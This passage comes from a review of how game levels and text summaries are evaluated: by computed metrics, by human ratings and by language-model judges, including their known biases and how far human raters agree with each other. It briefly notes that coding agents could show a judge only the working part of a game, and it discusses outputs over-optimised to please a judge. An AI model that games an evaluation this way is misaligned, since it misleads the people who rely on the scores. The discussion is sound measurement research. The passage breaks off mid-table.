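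One remedy for repetitive levels is to search for many good levels at once. Fontaine and colleagues tested quality-diversity algorithms, which divide the possible levels into a grid, for instance by the number of enemies and the number of tiles high above the ground, and keep the most solvable level in each cell. Their best algorithm filled 21.5% of the cells, and the agent could finish about three quarters of the levels the algorithm found.

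They also had 91 participants watch videos of the agent playing ten of these levels and rate how hard each level would be for a person. Levels with more high tiles or more enemies were rated harder, but high tiles had the stronger effect. On the short Notch levels, the number of enemies had been the best predictor. The researchers explain that the agent in the videos mostly ignored enemies, so the viewers may have judged the agent's run more than the level.

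In a second study, 86 people rated how similar ten levels were to two human-made ones, and tile-pattern divergence predicted their ratings. This supports the metric, because the levels came from a search that had deliberately pushed the divergence to high and low values. But ten levels is a very small sample, and participants in both studies were not asked about enjoyment.

### Newer benchmarks and language models

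*The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, from 2025, gives researchers a common set of generation problems. It measures quality, diversity and control each as the percentage of a generator's output that passes the problem's criteria. The advantage is that a generator gains nothing by pushing a metric to extremes once it has passed, but a level that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one.

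Language models that generate levels need similar targets. *ChatGPT4PCG 2 Competition* (2024) describes a contest in writing prompts that make ChatGPT generate levels for Science Birds, a clone of Angry Birds. After the 2023 contest, the organisers made diversity a key metric because repetitive levels bore players. *ScriptDoctor* (2025) has language models write whole puzzle games, which a search algorithm then tests by playing them. It uses a small puzzle-game language partly because programs can play the results, and notes that games in general still need human evaluation. *Real-Time World Crafting* (2025), in which a language model generates game behaviours instead of levels, collected ratings from only six players, and these correlated weakly with the automatic ratings.

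### Levels built from pieces that people have rated

Reis, Lelis and Gal (2015), in *Human Computation for Procedural Content Generation in Platform Games*, replaced the fitness function with people. Their system borrows the tension arc from storytelling, in which tension builds to a climax and drops before the end:

1. Volunteers play and rate short pieces of level from the Notch generator, the same ones that Summerville and colleagues later used to test metrics. The scale for enjoyment, looks and difficulty runs from 1 to 9, where 1 means most enjoyable, best-looking or hardest.
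2. The researchers choose an arc, which sets a target difficulty for each of eight positions. Their main arc gets harder up to the fifth and sixth pieces and easier again in the last two.
3. For each position, the program takes the pieces with the target difficulty and finds the 50 most enjoyable and the 50 best-looking. It picks a piece at random from those on both lists.
4. It joins the eight pieces into a level 160 tiles wide.

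Short pieces keep the amount of rating manageable. If one piece in 100 is good, people have to rate about 100 to find one. A piece twice as long is good only if both halves are, so finding one would take about 10,000 ratings. In a pilot study, a piece took about 20 seconds to play, and at that rate the 2,715 evaluations in the final collection took about 15 hours of play.

The ratings also reflect easy routes, which an enemy count does not. In one piece that Reis and colleagues show, for example, a hill lets the player avoid the enemies.

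In *Procedural Generation of Game Maps with Human-in-the-Loop Algorithms*, Lelis, Reis and Gal (2018) had 53 people play a level from each of three generators. The participants rated each level's enjoyment, looks and difficulty on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant most enjoyable, best-looking or hardest.

| Generator | Enjoyment | Looks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated pieces | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3.45 |
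| Notch | 2.83 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| ORE | 3.56 | 3.32 | 3.09 |

The levels made of rated pieces looked significantly better than those of both other generators. They were also significantly more enjoyable than ORE's, but not than Notch's (p = 0.082). Notch is the fairer comparison because it made the pieces, so the levels differ only in the selection of pieces and the arc. The original test with 34 players gave the same pattern, but it isn't independent confirmation. Lelis and colleagues describe their study as an extension of earlier work, and their separate comparison of arcs reports the same averages as the 37-player study by Mariño and colleagues.

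The gain in enjoyment may be small because the selection was mild and the ratings were noisy. If the 1,437 rated pieces were spread evenly over the nine difficulty ratings, each rating would have about 160 pieces, and the 50 most enjoyable would be nearly a third of them. Two volunteers' enjoyment ratings of the same pieces correlated at 0.45, so a piece that one person rates two points better than average should, on average, be only about 0.9 points better than average for another person.

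The whole level may also matter more for enjoyment than for looks. In the 37-player comparison, the choice of arc affected enjoyment but not looks. One volunteer wrote that the pieces were "too short to be fun". Rating pieces may therefore work better for improving how a level looks than how it plays.

### How much of this evidence comes from people

Few of these experiments involved human judges, and fewer still involved players:

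| Study | What guided the generator | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Volz and colleagues | Solvability and jumps | No ratings |
| Summerville and Mateas | Example levels with paths | No ratings |
| Wang and colleagues | Fun formulas and solvability | No ratings |
| Fontaine and colleagues | Solvability and variety | 91 rated difficulty from videos, 86 rated similarity |
| Bhaumik and colleagues | Reachable gold | 18 compared pictures |
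| Reis and colleagues | Human ratings of pieces | 34 played and rated levels |
| Lelis and colleagues | Human ratings of pieces | 53 played and rated levels |

None of the studies in the table asked people to play levels from a generator that had optimised a computed metric. People played the levels in only two studies, and in both the generator had used human ratings.

A non-exhaustive search found no studies that track players' ratings as a generator optimises a level metric more and more strongly. In such experiments on summaries, moderate optimisation helped and further optimisation did harm. The same may be true of levels. Making an impossible level solvable is surely an improvement, but nobody seems to have measured when further optimisation stops helping.

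In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could run a search like that of Volz and colleagues, save the best level after 10, 100 and 1,000 evaluations, and have players rate all three without knowing which is which. They would need to repeat this over many searches because a single level can be good or bad by luck.

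## Language models as judges of summaries and games

Human ratings of summaries and levels are slow to collect, so since 2023 many researchers have asked language models for ratings instead. A language-model judge needs neither the reference summary that ROUGE requires nor the hand-weighted formula that leniency requires. Researchers describe their criteria in words, and the model returns a score. They still have to check whether the scores track people's opinions.

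### How a judge works

A judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that contains instructions, criteria and the output to assess. *World Craft* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) prints several such prompts for a system that turns written descriptions into small game scenes. One gives Google's Gemini-3-Pro the role of an interior design critic and a floor plan with the floor in green and the objects in red. The plan shows only these coloured areas, so the model can't tell a bed from a bookcase. The prompt describes each band of a scale from 0 to 10. A room whose entrance is completely blocked gets 0 to 2, and one that people can walk through but that looks randomly arranged gets 5 or 6. The model returns a score and a short reason.

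Other judges compare two outputs and choose the better one, as Stiennon's raters did. This avoids scores that bunch together, but comparing many systems in pairs takes many more calls to the model.

An early example of a scoring judge is G-Eval, from 2023. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, describe its two main ideas. The model works through the evaluation step by step, and the final score uses the probability of every possible mark instead of just the likeliest one:

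score = sum of (mark × probability of that mark)

Suppose the model gives one summary a 20% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 20% of a 5. For another summary, the chances are 5%, 55% and 40%. The most likely mark is 4 in both cases, but the weighted scores are 4.0 and 4.35. Weighting can therefore distinguish between summaries that would otherwise tie, which is useful when most summaries are good.

If researchers can't see a model's probabilities, they can ask it the same question many times and average the answers. In this example, 20 answers per summary would barely be enough to detect the difference of 0.35, because its standard error would still be about 0.19. Averaging removes only random variation, not a consistent bias toward padded summaries.

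Oliva and colleagues cite several studies in which differently worded prompts produced different scores for the same quality. They also cite Chiang and Lee (2023), who found that asking a model to explain its ratings brought those ratings significantly closer to people's.

### Judges of written text

Language-model judges generally agree with people better than word-matching metrics do, but often only slightly. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Li and others in which the judges' correlations with human ratings were higher than those of older metrics but still low to moderate. The correlations also varied a lot between methods.

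Some of the evidence on summaries comes from SummEval. GPTScore, which uses language models to score qualities such as fluency and coherence, was first tested partly on this dataset. SummEval's summaries predate today's models, so a good result there doesn't show that a judge can choose between two summaries from current models.

In a more recent story-completion experiment, Hossain and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. Its correlations with the two annotators were lowest for faithfulness to the surrounding story (0.545 and 0.539), even though the annotators agreed with each other relatively well on it. This weakness is disappointing because faithfulness is also what ROUGE detects least well.

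The most surprising result of that experiment was that Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, got the highest average mark from the judge (4.02 out of 5), while Llama-3.3-70B never averaged more than 3.71. But the average of five formulas, including ROUGE-1, put the larger model ahead (0.375 against 0.342 with the same type of prompt). Across all the models, the formulas' rankings correlated only weakly with the judge's.

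There are too few human ratings to show whether the judge or the formulas ranked the two models correctly. If the 300 answers are spread evenly over 20 models, each model has only 15. If marks for single answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two averages of 15 answers has a standard error of 0.37, which is larger than the gap between the two models. The validation therefore supports the judge's marks for single answers more than the ranking of models.

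### Building a judge from 80 ratings

A general prompt may miss what the users of a particular program care about. AutoMetrics tries to work this out from a small set of human ratings, which can be as simple as thumbs up or down. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and some rated outputs, and proposes criteria. By default, this produces 17 judges: ten with a single criterion each, five with a detailed scale, one with rated examples in its prompt, and one whose prompt a program has optimised.
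2. A search picks the 30 most relevant metrics from these judges and a bank of 48 published metrics.
3. A regression on the human ratings weights the 30 metrics, keeps the five with the largest weights, and weights those again. It then drops any generated judge with a negative weight.
4. The program writes a report with the weights and correlations, so that users can check whether the criteria make sense.

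The regression in step 3 is partial least squares, which suits a problem with nearly as many metrics as ratings. It puts all the metrics on the same scale and finds the weighted sum that varies most closely with the human ratings:

weights = those that maximise (covariance of the weighted sum with the ratings)², where the squares of the weights add up to 1

When there is only one weighted sum, as here, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If two metrics have correlations of 0.4 and 0.3, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6. Ordinary regression would also correct for the overlap between metrics, which can produce erratic weights with so few ratings.

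Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, none of them summarisation. The table shows Kendall's τ with human ratings when Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was the judge. The plain judge received the same instructions as the human raters. The ranges are 95% intervals over five runs.

| What people judged | Best existing metric | Plain judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.246 | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.316 ± 0.02 |
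| Chatbot answers | 0.327 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.382 ± 0.05 |
| Code suggestions | 0.138 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.145 ± 0.00 |
| Travel plans | 0.074 | 0.276 ± 0.19 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

AutoMetrics scores highest in every row, though three of its leads are small. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.342 corresponds to 67% agreement on which of two outputs is better, and a τ of 0.145 to 57%. The paper reports that AutoMetrics' largest gain over a plain judge is 33.4%, for product descriptions, but the coefficients in the paper's table (0.382 and 0.272) imply about 40%.

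The intervals also make the results look more certain than they are. They show how much τ varied across reruns of the method, but probably not how much it would vary with other test items. The best existing metric for travel plans has an interval of ±0.00, although only 72 plans were rated and 37 of them were used for training, leaving at most 35 for testing. With 35 items and no real relationship, τ would range from about −0.23 to 0.23 by chance.

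The results for travel plans were unstable. When OpenAI's smaller model GPT-4o-mini did the judging, AutoMetrics scored −0.034 ± 0.17, worse than the plain judge's 0.199. This contradicts the paper's claim that AutoMetrics is the best option regardless of dataset or model. Ryan and colleagues also found that judges built with one model do worse when another model runs them, so a team that upgrades its model should rebuild its judges.

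On the three largest datasets, the method's performance levelled off after about 80 ratings. With fewer ratings, leaving out the published metrics often helped, because when there are so many candidates, some will match a handful of ratings by luck.

The researchers also tested whether the scores change with quality but not with irrelevant edits. When a language model deliberately made outputs worse, the AutoMetrics score fell in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Scores changed little when edits only rephrased or reordered the text. These results are encouraging, but such damage is probably easier to detect than the difference between two decent outputs.

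### Length, position and familiar writing

Some of the errors that language models make as judges are systematic, so averaging over many outputs won't remove them. Oliva and colleagues list a preference for longer outputs among the known biases, citing two papers from 2024. They also cite Chiesurin and others (2023) for the risk that a polished but inaccurate answer gets a high score. AlpacaEval LC, a judge based on GPT-4, corrects for length.

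People often prefer longer summaries, so a language-model judge that rates them higher isn't always wrong. Comparing edited summaries with the originals, as Stiennon's team did for the reward model, would show whether the judge gives length more weight than people do.

A judge that compares two outputs can also favour the one it reads first. Suppose it picks the first in 70% of pairs of equal quality. If system A always comes first, A will appear to beat an equally good system B by 70 to 30. Randomising the order makes the overall result fair but leaves many individual verdicts wrong. Researchers can run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and count verdicts that change with the order as ties. Judges that score one output at a time avoid the problem.

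Language model judges are also known to give higher scores to text that resembles what they would write. Oliva and colleagues call this familiarity bias, and it matters most when a judge scores its own outputs or those of a related model. *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with current models. The main judge was Qwen3-235B, and three of the 14 models compared also came from the Qwen family.

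The paper compared 27 pairs of generated games, each with one game by Qwen3.8 Max and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The Qwen judge ranked the Qwen game higher in 13 pairs. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored the code and behaviour instead, the Qwen game ranked higher in 15. The paper calls Sol an independent judge, but Sol is closely related to Terra. That makes the test more sensitive, because if each judge favoured its own model family, the Qwen judge should have picked more Qwen games than Sol did, but it picked slightly fewer.

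This is mildly reassuring, but the test is too small to rule out a moderate preference. The two judges disagreed on only six pairs, and the difference would have been statistically significant only if all six had gone the same way. A Qwen model also scored the games' appearance in both conditions. The six reversals are a more practical warning for anyone using a judge to compare similar models, since changing the judge changed the winner in 22% of pairs.

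The evidence on whether the judges of 2026 still favour length or the first position is much thinner.

### Games built from a specification

A game is harder to judge than a summary because a judge can't read it from start to finish. Cai and colleagues asked models to write complete small games, such as Snake and Tetris, from detailed specifications using Pygame, a Python library. A program runs each game and records what happens, and the judges work from these records, screenshots and the source code.

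The text judge checks the game's behaviour against a list of requirements in five areas, such as rules and how the game ends. It also looks for additions and changes that conflict with the specification, and gives each area a deviation level from 0 to 3. The score for an area is

score = 100 × (share of requirements met − deviation level ÷ 3), with a minimum of 0

A game that meets 80% of the requirements in an area and has a deviation level of 1 therefore scores 47. The penalty should discourage models from adding features just to raise the judge's score.

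A second judge, which can process images, scores the game's appearance and its visual feedback to the player. As a short test, it also chooses the next move from a screenshot. If the screenshot doesn't show what the player needs to know, the judge should choose the wrong move.

Five annotators then assessed 585 of the generated games, rating a selection of requirements on the same scales as the text judge. The reported Spearman correlations were 0.779 for specified behaviour and 0.564 for visual and interactive quality. These coefficients are based on fewer than 585 games. Thirty games were used to train the annotators or measure their agreement. For the other 555, annotators marked 2,045 of 5,550 questions as impossible to answer, which left 243 games with complete behaviour ratings and 295 with complete visual ratings.

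Those samples are still large enough for fairly precise estimates, with approximate 95% intervals of 0.72 to 0.82 for behaviour and 0.48 to 0.64 for visual quality. The bigger worry is that annotators may have mostly skipped games with confusing or missing evidence, in which case the correlations describe the easier cases.

The overall figures also hide large differences between areas:

| Quality | Games | Spearman |
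|---|---|---|
| Required objects are present | 438 | 0.049 |
| Player's actions work | 384 | 0.466 |
| Rules work | 314 | 0.551 |
| Game changes over time as specified | 391 | 0.521 |
| Goals and endings work | 277 | 0.805 |
| Appearance | 430 | 0.617 |
| Visual feedback | 369 | 0.482 |
| Right move chosen from a screenshot | 313 | 0.540 |

The near-zero correlation in the first row understates how close the judge's scores for required objects were to people's. They differed by only 0.12 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Most of these games probably had nearly all the required objects, which would leave little difference between games to rank.

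Part of the gap between behaviour and visual quality arises because the judge's official score used two screenshot questions, while the annotators answered only one. When the researchers used the same question for both, the correlation for visual quality rose from 0.564 to 0.692. When choosing between two moves, the judge and the annotators agreed 88.5% of the time.

All of these correlations compare scores for individual games, pooled over 15 types of game and many models. On average, the easy types scored 71 overall and the hard ones 58, so a judge could get a good correlation partly by giving lower scores to complicated games. The figures don't show how well a judge would choose between two versions of Snake. Cai and colleagues also point out that the correlations don't compare rankings of models, although the benchmark is meant for ranking models.

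It is also unclear how closely people agree with each other, which limits how well a judge can match their ratings. On the ten shared games with usable ratings of appearance, the annotators' agreement was close to zero (0.049, where 1 is perfect agreement). If people agreed that little, the judge could hardly have reached a correlation of 0.617 with them. The ten games were probably too few or too similar to give a useful estimate of agreement.

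### A judge that is sometimes too generous

In *GameCraft-Bench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the judge something closer to actual play. They asked coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and tests software, to build games in Godot, an open-source game engine. The agents also had to submit recordings of mouse and keyboard input that demonstrated the game. A program replayed these inputs and took two frames per second from the resulting video. GPT-5.5 then scored the frames against a list of requirements that the agents never saw.

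Two frames per second are enough to show whether a card game updates the score, but they show much less about whether a jump responds on time, because the frames are half a second apart and a delay of a fifth of a second can fall between them.

The scores were very stable, with a standard deviation of 0.005 or less (apparently on a scale from 0 to 1) when the researchers ran the judge ten times on the same frames. Because stable scores can still be wrong, the researchers also compared the judge with people on games built by one agent, Kimi-K2.6.

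| Type of game | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Card | 18.75 | 18.48 |
| Idle | 32.89 | 41.65 |
| Racing | 17.42 | 19.81 |
| All | 22.69 | 26.02 |

On a 100-point scale, the judge scored games about 3 points higher than people did overall, and almost 9 points higher for idle games, in which progress continues with little input. Its scores were more than 5 points higher than people's for both the amount of content and the art, but 6 points lower for how clearly the game shows what is happening. The judge may have been counting features that people thought had little substance.

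The benchmark has five card games, four idle games and four racing games. Weighting the three averages by these counts reproduces the overall scores exactly, so the comparison seems to rest on 13 games. Luo and colleagues fairly describe it as a calibration check rather than a definitive study of agreement. They report no correlation, so the check doesn't show whether the judge ranks games in the same order as people do.

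The judge's generosity varied from −0.3 to 8.8 points between types of game. It could also vary between agents, which could distort their ranking in a way that equal generosity to all of them would not. The top two agents in the benchmark were only about 2 points apart, at 41.46 and 39.49. The second ran on GPT-5.5, the same model as the judge, and the human comparison included only Kimi's games, so it could not show whether the judge favoured that agent.

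### Correlations above 0.90 from four systems

Sun and colleagues report the highest correlations. Their system builds indoor scenes, such as a bathhouse or a study, for games in which computer-controlled characters live together. They scored the scenes with eight metrics. Some measure the layout, such as the share of scenes without colliding objects. For others, Gemini-3-Pro judges whether objects are in sensible places, have plausible sizes or fill the room well.

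To validate the metrics, five experienced game players compared pictures of scenes that four systems had made from 150 descriptions. They saw two scenes at a time and said which had the more sensible layout, which had the richer content and which matched the description more closely. Sun and colleagues report an average correlation above 0.90 between the metrics and these choices, and conclude that the metrics are reliable.

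Each correlation seems to be calculated from only four points, one per system, although the human scores may be based on thousands of choices. For object placement, the four systems averaged 7.47, 4.72, 3.77 and 3.03 errors, and people preferred their layouts in 28%, 47%, 46% and 78% of comparisons. Pearson's coefficient for these four pairs of numbers is −0.86, which matches the published value. The same calculation for the other metrics gives coefficients within 0.04 of the published ones.

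Four points can easily produce a high correlation by chance. If two sets of four normally distributed numbers are unrelated, every value of Pearson's coefficient between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The coefficient will therefore be above 0.90 or below −0.90 one time in ten, and above 0.86 or below −0.86 about one time in seven.

The choice of systems also made the task easy. One was a fairly small model without special training, two were much stronger general models, and the last was the researchers' own trained system. A hypothetical metric that only identified the best and worst systems, giving the small model 0, both general models 0.5 and the trained system 1, would correlate with the layout preferences at 0.98. The result is reasonable evidence that the metrics can detect large differences between systems, but almost no evidence about whether they can distinguish similar systems or judge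 single scenes.

A second experiment in the same paper is more informative about judges that choose between outputs. The researchers compared their system with two commercial coding agents, Cursor and Antigravity, on 15 descriptions. Five people and a model that can process images each chose between pairs of scenes.

| System | Preferred by people | Preferred by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 23% | 35% |
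| Antigravity | 35% | 39% |
| World Craft | 92% | 76% |

The model ranked the three systems as people did, but its preferences were weaker. A judge that agreed with people except for a random mistake in one comparison out of five would give 34%, 41% and 75%, very close to the model's results. Such mistakes matter little when one system is far ahead, but they would make it hard to separate Cursor from Antigravity.

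The table below sets the human checks side by side. In all of them except the last, people and judges scored single outputs.

| Study | Result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Spearman 0.60 and 0.56 | 300 answers |
| Ryan and colleagues | Kendall 0.15 to 0.38 | Five test sets, the smallest with at most 35 items |
| Cai and colleagues, behaviour | Spearman 0.78 | 243 games |
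| Cai and colleagues, visual quality | Spearman 0.56 | 295 games |
| Luo and colleagues | Judge 3.3 points higher | Apparently 13 games |
| Sun and colleagues | Pearson 0.86 to 0.99, ignoring sign | Averages of four systems |

The correlations of 0.78 for 243 games are far better evidence than the 0.99 for four systems.

### Outputs made to please the judge

A language-model judge could be over-optimised, as Stiennon's reward model was. The human checks above mostly cover outputs that nobody had optimised for the judge's score.

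Cai and colleagues came closest to testing a mild version of this in games. They gave three models the detailed specification, either alone or with a checklist derived from the judge's requirements. The average overall score was 68.6 without the checklist and 68.4 with it, so the checklist didn't raise scores. However, the models received no scores and had only one attempt, and over-optimisation usually comes from repeated attempts.

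The agents in the Godot experiment could influence the judge more, because they chose which parts of the game it saw. For some requirements, the benchmark counts only the best result from all the recordings, so an agent could show only the one level that works. Hiding the list of requirements makes this harder, but an agent can still detect which parts of its game are broken without the list.

The World Craft system corrected each scene up to four times, using feedback from a program that checked for collisions and blocked rooms and a language model that looked for other faults. Collisions and connected rooms were also among the evaluation metrics. The judge, Gemini-3-Pro, had also generated the system's training data. People preferred the resulting scenes too, so the high scores weren't only due to the judge's bias. But the system differed from the systems it was compared with in training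 as well as in the corrections, so the comparison can't show whether more correction kept improving the scenes for people. Asking the five players to compare scenes before and after each round of correction would have tested that.

Ryan and colleagues optimised directly for their judges' scores, although the task was customer service rather than summaries or games. They used tau-bench, in which a program handles requests from simulated airline customers and a checker records whether it succeeded. AutoMetrics built three judges from eight attempts at each of 25 training tasks. An optimiser then rewrote the program's instructions to raise the judges' scores.

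On 25 new tasks, optimising for the real measure of success raised the success rate from 60% to 72% (±6 points). Optimising for the judges' verdicts instead gave 68% (±11), a difference of one task, so the judges worked about as well as the real measure. After 2,000 attempts there was no sign that higher scores had come at the expense of real success, though this could be checked only because success in that task has a definite answer.

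## How far human judges agree with one another

There is no single correct summary or game level, so researchers check metrics against people's ratings, which can also be wrong. A metric may correlate weakly with human ratings because the metric is poor, because the raters were careless, or because they wanted different things.

### How noise lowers a correlation

The reliability of a set of scores is how closely they would match a second set for the same outputs, collected in the same way. It runs from 0 (pure chance) to 1. If two people rate the same outputs, the correlation between them estimates the reliability of one person's ratings. A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 connects reliability with the correlation that researchers observe:

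observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

ROUGE always gives the same score for the same summary and reference, but its score changes with the reference, so its reliability is below 1 too. Suppose its reliability is 0.9, the reliability of the human ratings is 0.4, and the true correlation between the two is 0.7. Researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.7 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.42, a loss statisticians call attenuation, and may well reject a decent metric.

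Averaging several people's ratings reduces it. If one rating has reliability r, the average of n ratings has

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five raters per output would raise the reliability in this example from 0.4 to 0.77 and the observed correlation from 0.42 to 0.58. Even with unlimited raters, the correlation would reach only 0.66, because the noise in the metric would remain.

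Reliability also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. Raters who agree on a mixture of terrible and excellent summaries will disagree about ten good ones, so it is risky to use the reliability from one study to correct the results of another. Small samples are also a problem, which may be why Cai and colleagues found almost no agreement about the appearance of ten generated games.

The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters make the same mistake, they agree perfectly and the formula makes no correction.

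### Checking facts instead of giving marks

Raters agree more when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split each reference summary into single facts. For example, "the council rejected the stadium plan on Tuesday" could be split into two facts, that the council rejected the plan and that it did so on Tuesday. Online workers then marked whether each fact appeared in a generated summary, and the summary's score was the share of facts they found. The researchers collected about 22,000 scores for 28 systems on three datasets.

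Workers from the same pool also rated some of the news summaries from 1 to 5 in three other ways. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also shows how closely ROUGE-1's ranking of the 12 news systems matched the ranking from each method, measured by Kendall's τ. The alpha for fact-checking comes from a larger set of summaries, and its τ comes from a version of the score that penalises summaries longer than the reference.

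| What the workers did | Agreement | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the summary without seeing the article | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| Rated how well it covered the article | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Rated its similarity to the reference | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Looked for facts from the reference | 0.76 | 0.64 |

ROUGE tracked human ratings best where the raters agreed poorly with one another. Each system's average covered 100 articles, with three workers rating each summary, so most of the noise in single ratings cancelled out. What raters were asked to compare therefore affected ROUGE's results much more than how well they agreed. ROUGE ranked the systems well when people compared summaries with a reference summary, but slightly worse than chance when they compared them with the article.

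The higher agreement was on how much a summary shares with the reference, which is a drawback because workers who rated the references against the articles gave them lower marks than the summaries of all four models in that comparison. The references got 2.94 out of 5, while GPT-3's summaries got the highest mark (3.76) despite having the lowest share of matching facts.

The alpha of 0.76 also measures agreement only on whether facts appear in the summaries, because the researchers had already split the references into facts. *QAPyramid* (2024) argues that different people put different amounts of information into each fact, which makes the method hard to reproduce. Liu and colleagues accept that the splitting is subjective, but argue that it should not favour any system because all the summaries are checked against the same list. This argument works well for ranking systems within one study,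 but less well for comparing scores between studies.

Human ratings of summary content units may not show how useful the units are for scoring summaries. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), three annotators gave similar, very high marks to units written by people and by a language model. The human-written units still led to substantially better scoring of individual summaries of shorter texts, so the annotators had apparently missed something useful about them.

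### Mistakes that raters share

The workers who rated summaries without seeing the article could only judge whether they liked the text. Across the 12 systems, their average marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the marks from workers who saw the article. Summary length had a correlation of 0.88 with the marks from workers who saw the article. Longer summaries can cover more, but the workers who couldn't check coverage preferred them almost as strongly (0.83). Liu and colleagues also looked at four workers individually and found that a worker's marks with the article were closer to that worker's own marks without it (0.40) than to other workers' marks with it (0.19).

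A shortcut that judges share can affect a whole research project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 choices in which hired labellers picked the best of four summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred its output to the reference summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

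The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries per dataset, they found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised model's. The supervised model scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 on both datasets, but the labellers overwhelmingly chose the copying model, and in this case they were probably right.

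The labellers' preference for copied text over the human-written references is harder to defend. The researchers suspect some labellers just checked whether a summary was copied, because that is quick. The experts in SummEval also rated the opening of an article above its reference, so a preference for copied text isn't always due to laziness. But labellers in the 2019 experiment chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the writer's own summary 97% of the time, even though many posts surely don't reach their main point that early.

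The agreement rates may also show that labellers and researchers applied different standards. On Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed on the best of four summaries 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller only 38%. Guessing would give 25%. If the labellers had shared the researchers' standard and only made more random errors, they should have agreed with the researchers more often than with each other. The evidence is weak, because the 38% figure has a margin of 5 points and the paper's main text gives the rate between researchers and labellers as 46%.

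Collecting more labels would not have given the judges a shared standard. Ziegler and colleagues suggest changing the task, for instance by asking people to describe or correct a summary's problems. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested directly for a mistake that raters share. They told language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and hid these instructions from the raters. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 sampled outputs for each type of error.

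Raters missed more factual errors in assertive text than in ordinary text. In cautious text, the researchers found fewer errors than usual, probably because these answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters reported more. The researchers admit that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but that alone seems unlikely to produce opposite results. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though this doesn't show which caused which.

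In a separate test, the raters agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also marked an answer as less factual when the researchers paired it with the wrong request, although its facts were the same. A bad general impression apparently lowered their other marks, as may have happened with the online workers in SummEval.

A metric's correlation with human raters can fall because it catches errors they miss. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain a false statement, and every rater notices only the same ten. A perfect fact-checker would flag all 20, but its correlation with the raters would be just 0.67. Because the raters agree completely, their reliability is 1, so Spearman's formula leaves the correlation at 0.67.

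### Close calls

Disagreement can also mean that two outputs are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked at the comparisons in Stiennon's data that more than one person had judged. Two summaries of a post about a road trip got 11 votes each. In another pair, about dating a married man, one summary got all 22 votes.

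Four reward models were each trained on a different set of 2,000 comparisons. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a deliberate spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. For each model, the table gives the best version's system-level correlations (τ) with the expert ratings in SummEval.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
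|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement was the worst throughout, as one would expect if many of its labels were nearly random. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels did better on coherence and relevance than the one trained on the highest agreement, and it predicted held-out choices most accurately. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model learns only superficial signs of quality from easy comparisons. This is plausible, but on coherence the spread's lead over the random set was only about four of SummEval's 120 pairs of systems. Gooding and Mansoor also tested the summarisers trained with these reward models only by ROUGE, so their results don't show which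 ones people would prefer.

An 11–11 vote could mean that all 22 people were more or less guessing, or that 11 of them firmly preferred one option and 11 the other. A reward model is trained on the same votes in either case.

### Why players differ

Lasting differences between judges seem more likely in games, because players help create the experience they rate. Skill is the most obvious cause. A jump that a practised player makes easily can stop a beginner, so a difficulty rating reflects both the level and the player's ability.

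Play style also changes what a player experiences in a level. In *Generating Game Levels of Diverse Behaviour Engagement*, Zhang, Bai and Liu (2022) built a Runner, a Killer and a Collector, the same three types of agent that Wang and colleagues used. On 15 original Mario levels, the Killer killed 65% of the enemies and the Runner 12%, while the Collector took 54% of the coins and the Runner 7%.

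The researchers then used the method of Volz and colleagues to evolve short levels for each agent. One fitness function counted game events, such as jumps, kills and coins collected. The table shows the average number of events when each agent played each group of 30 levels.

| Levels evolved for | Runner plays | Killer plays | Collector plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 13.0 | 12.9 | 14.3 |
| Killer | 8.5 | 17.6 | 16.2 |
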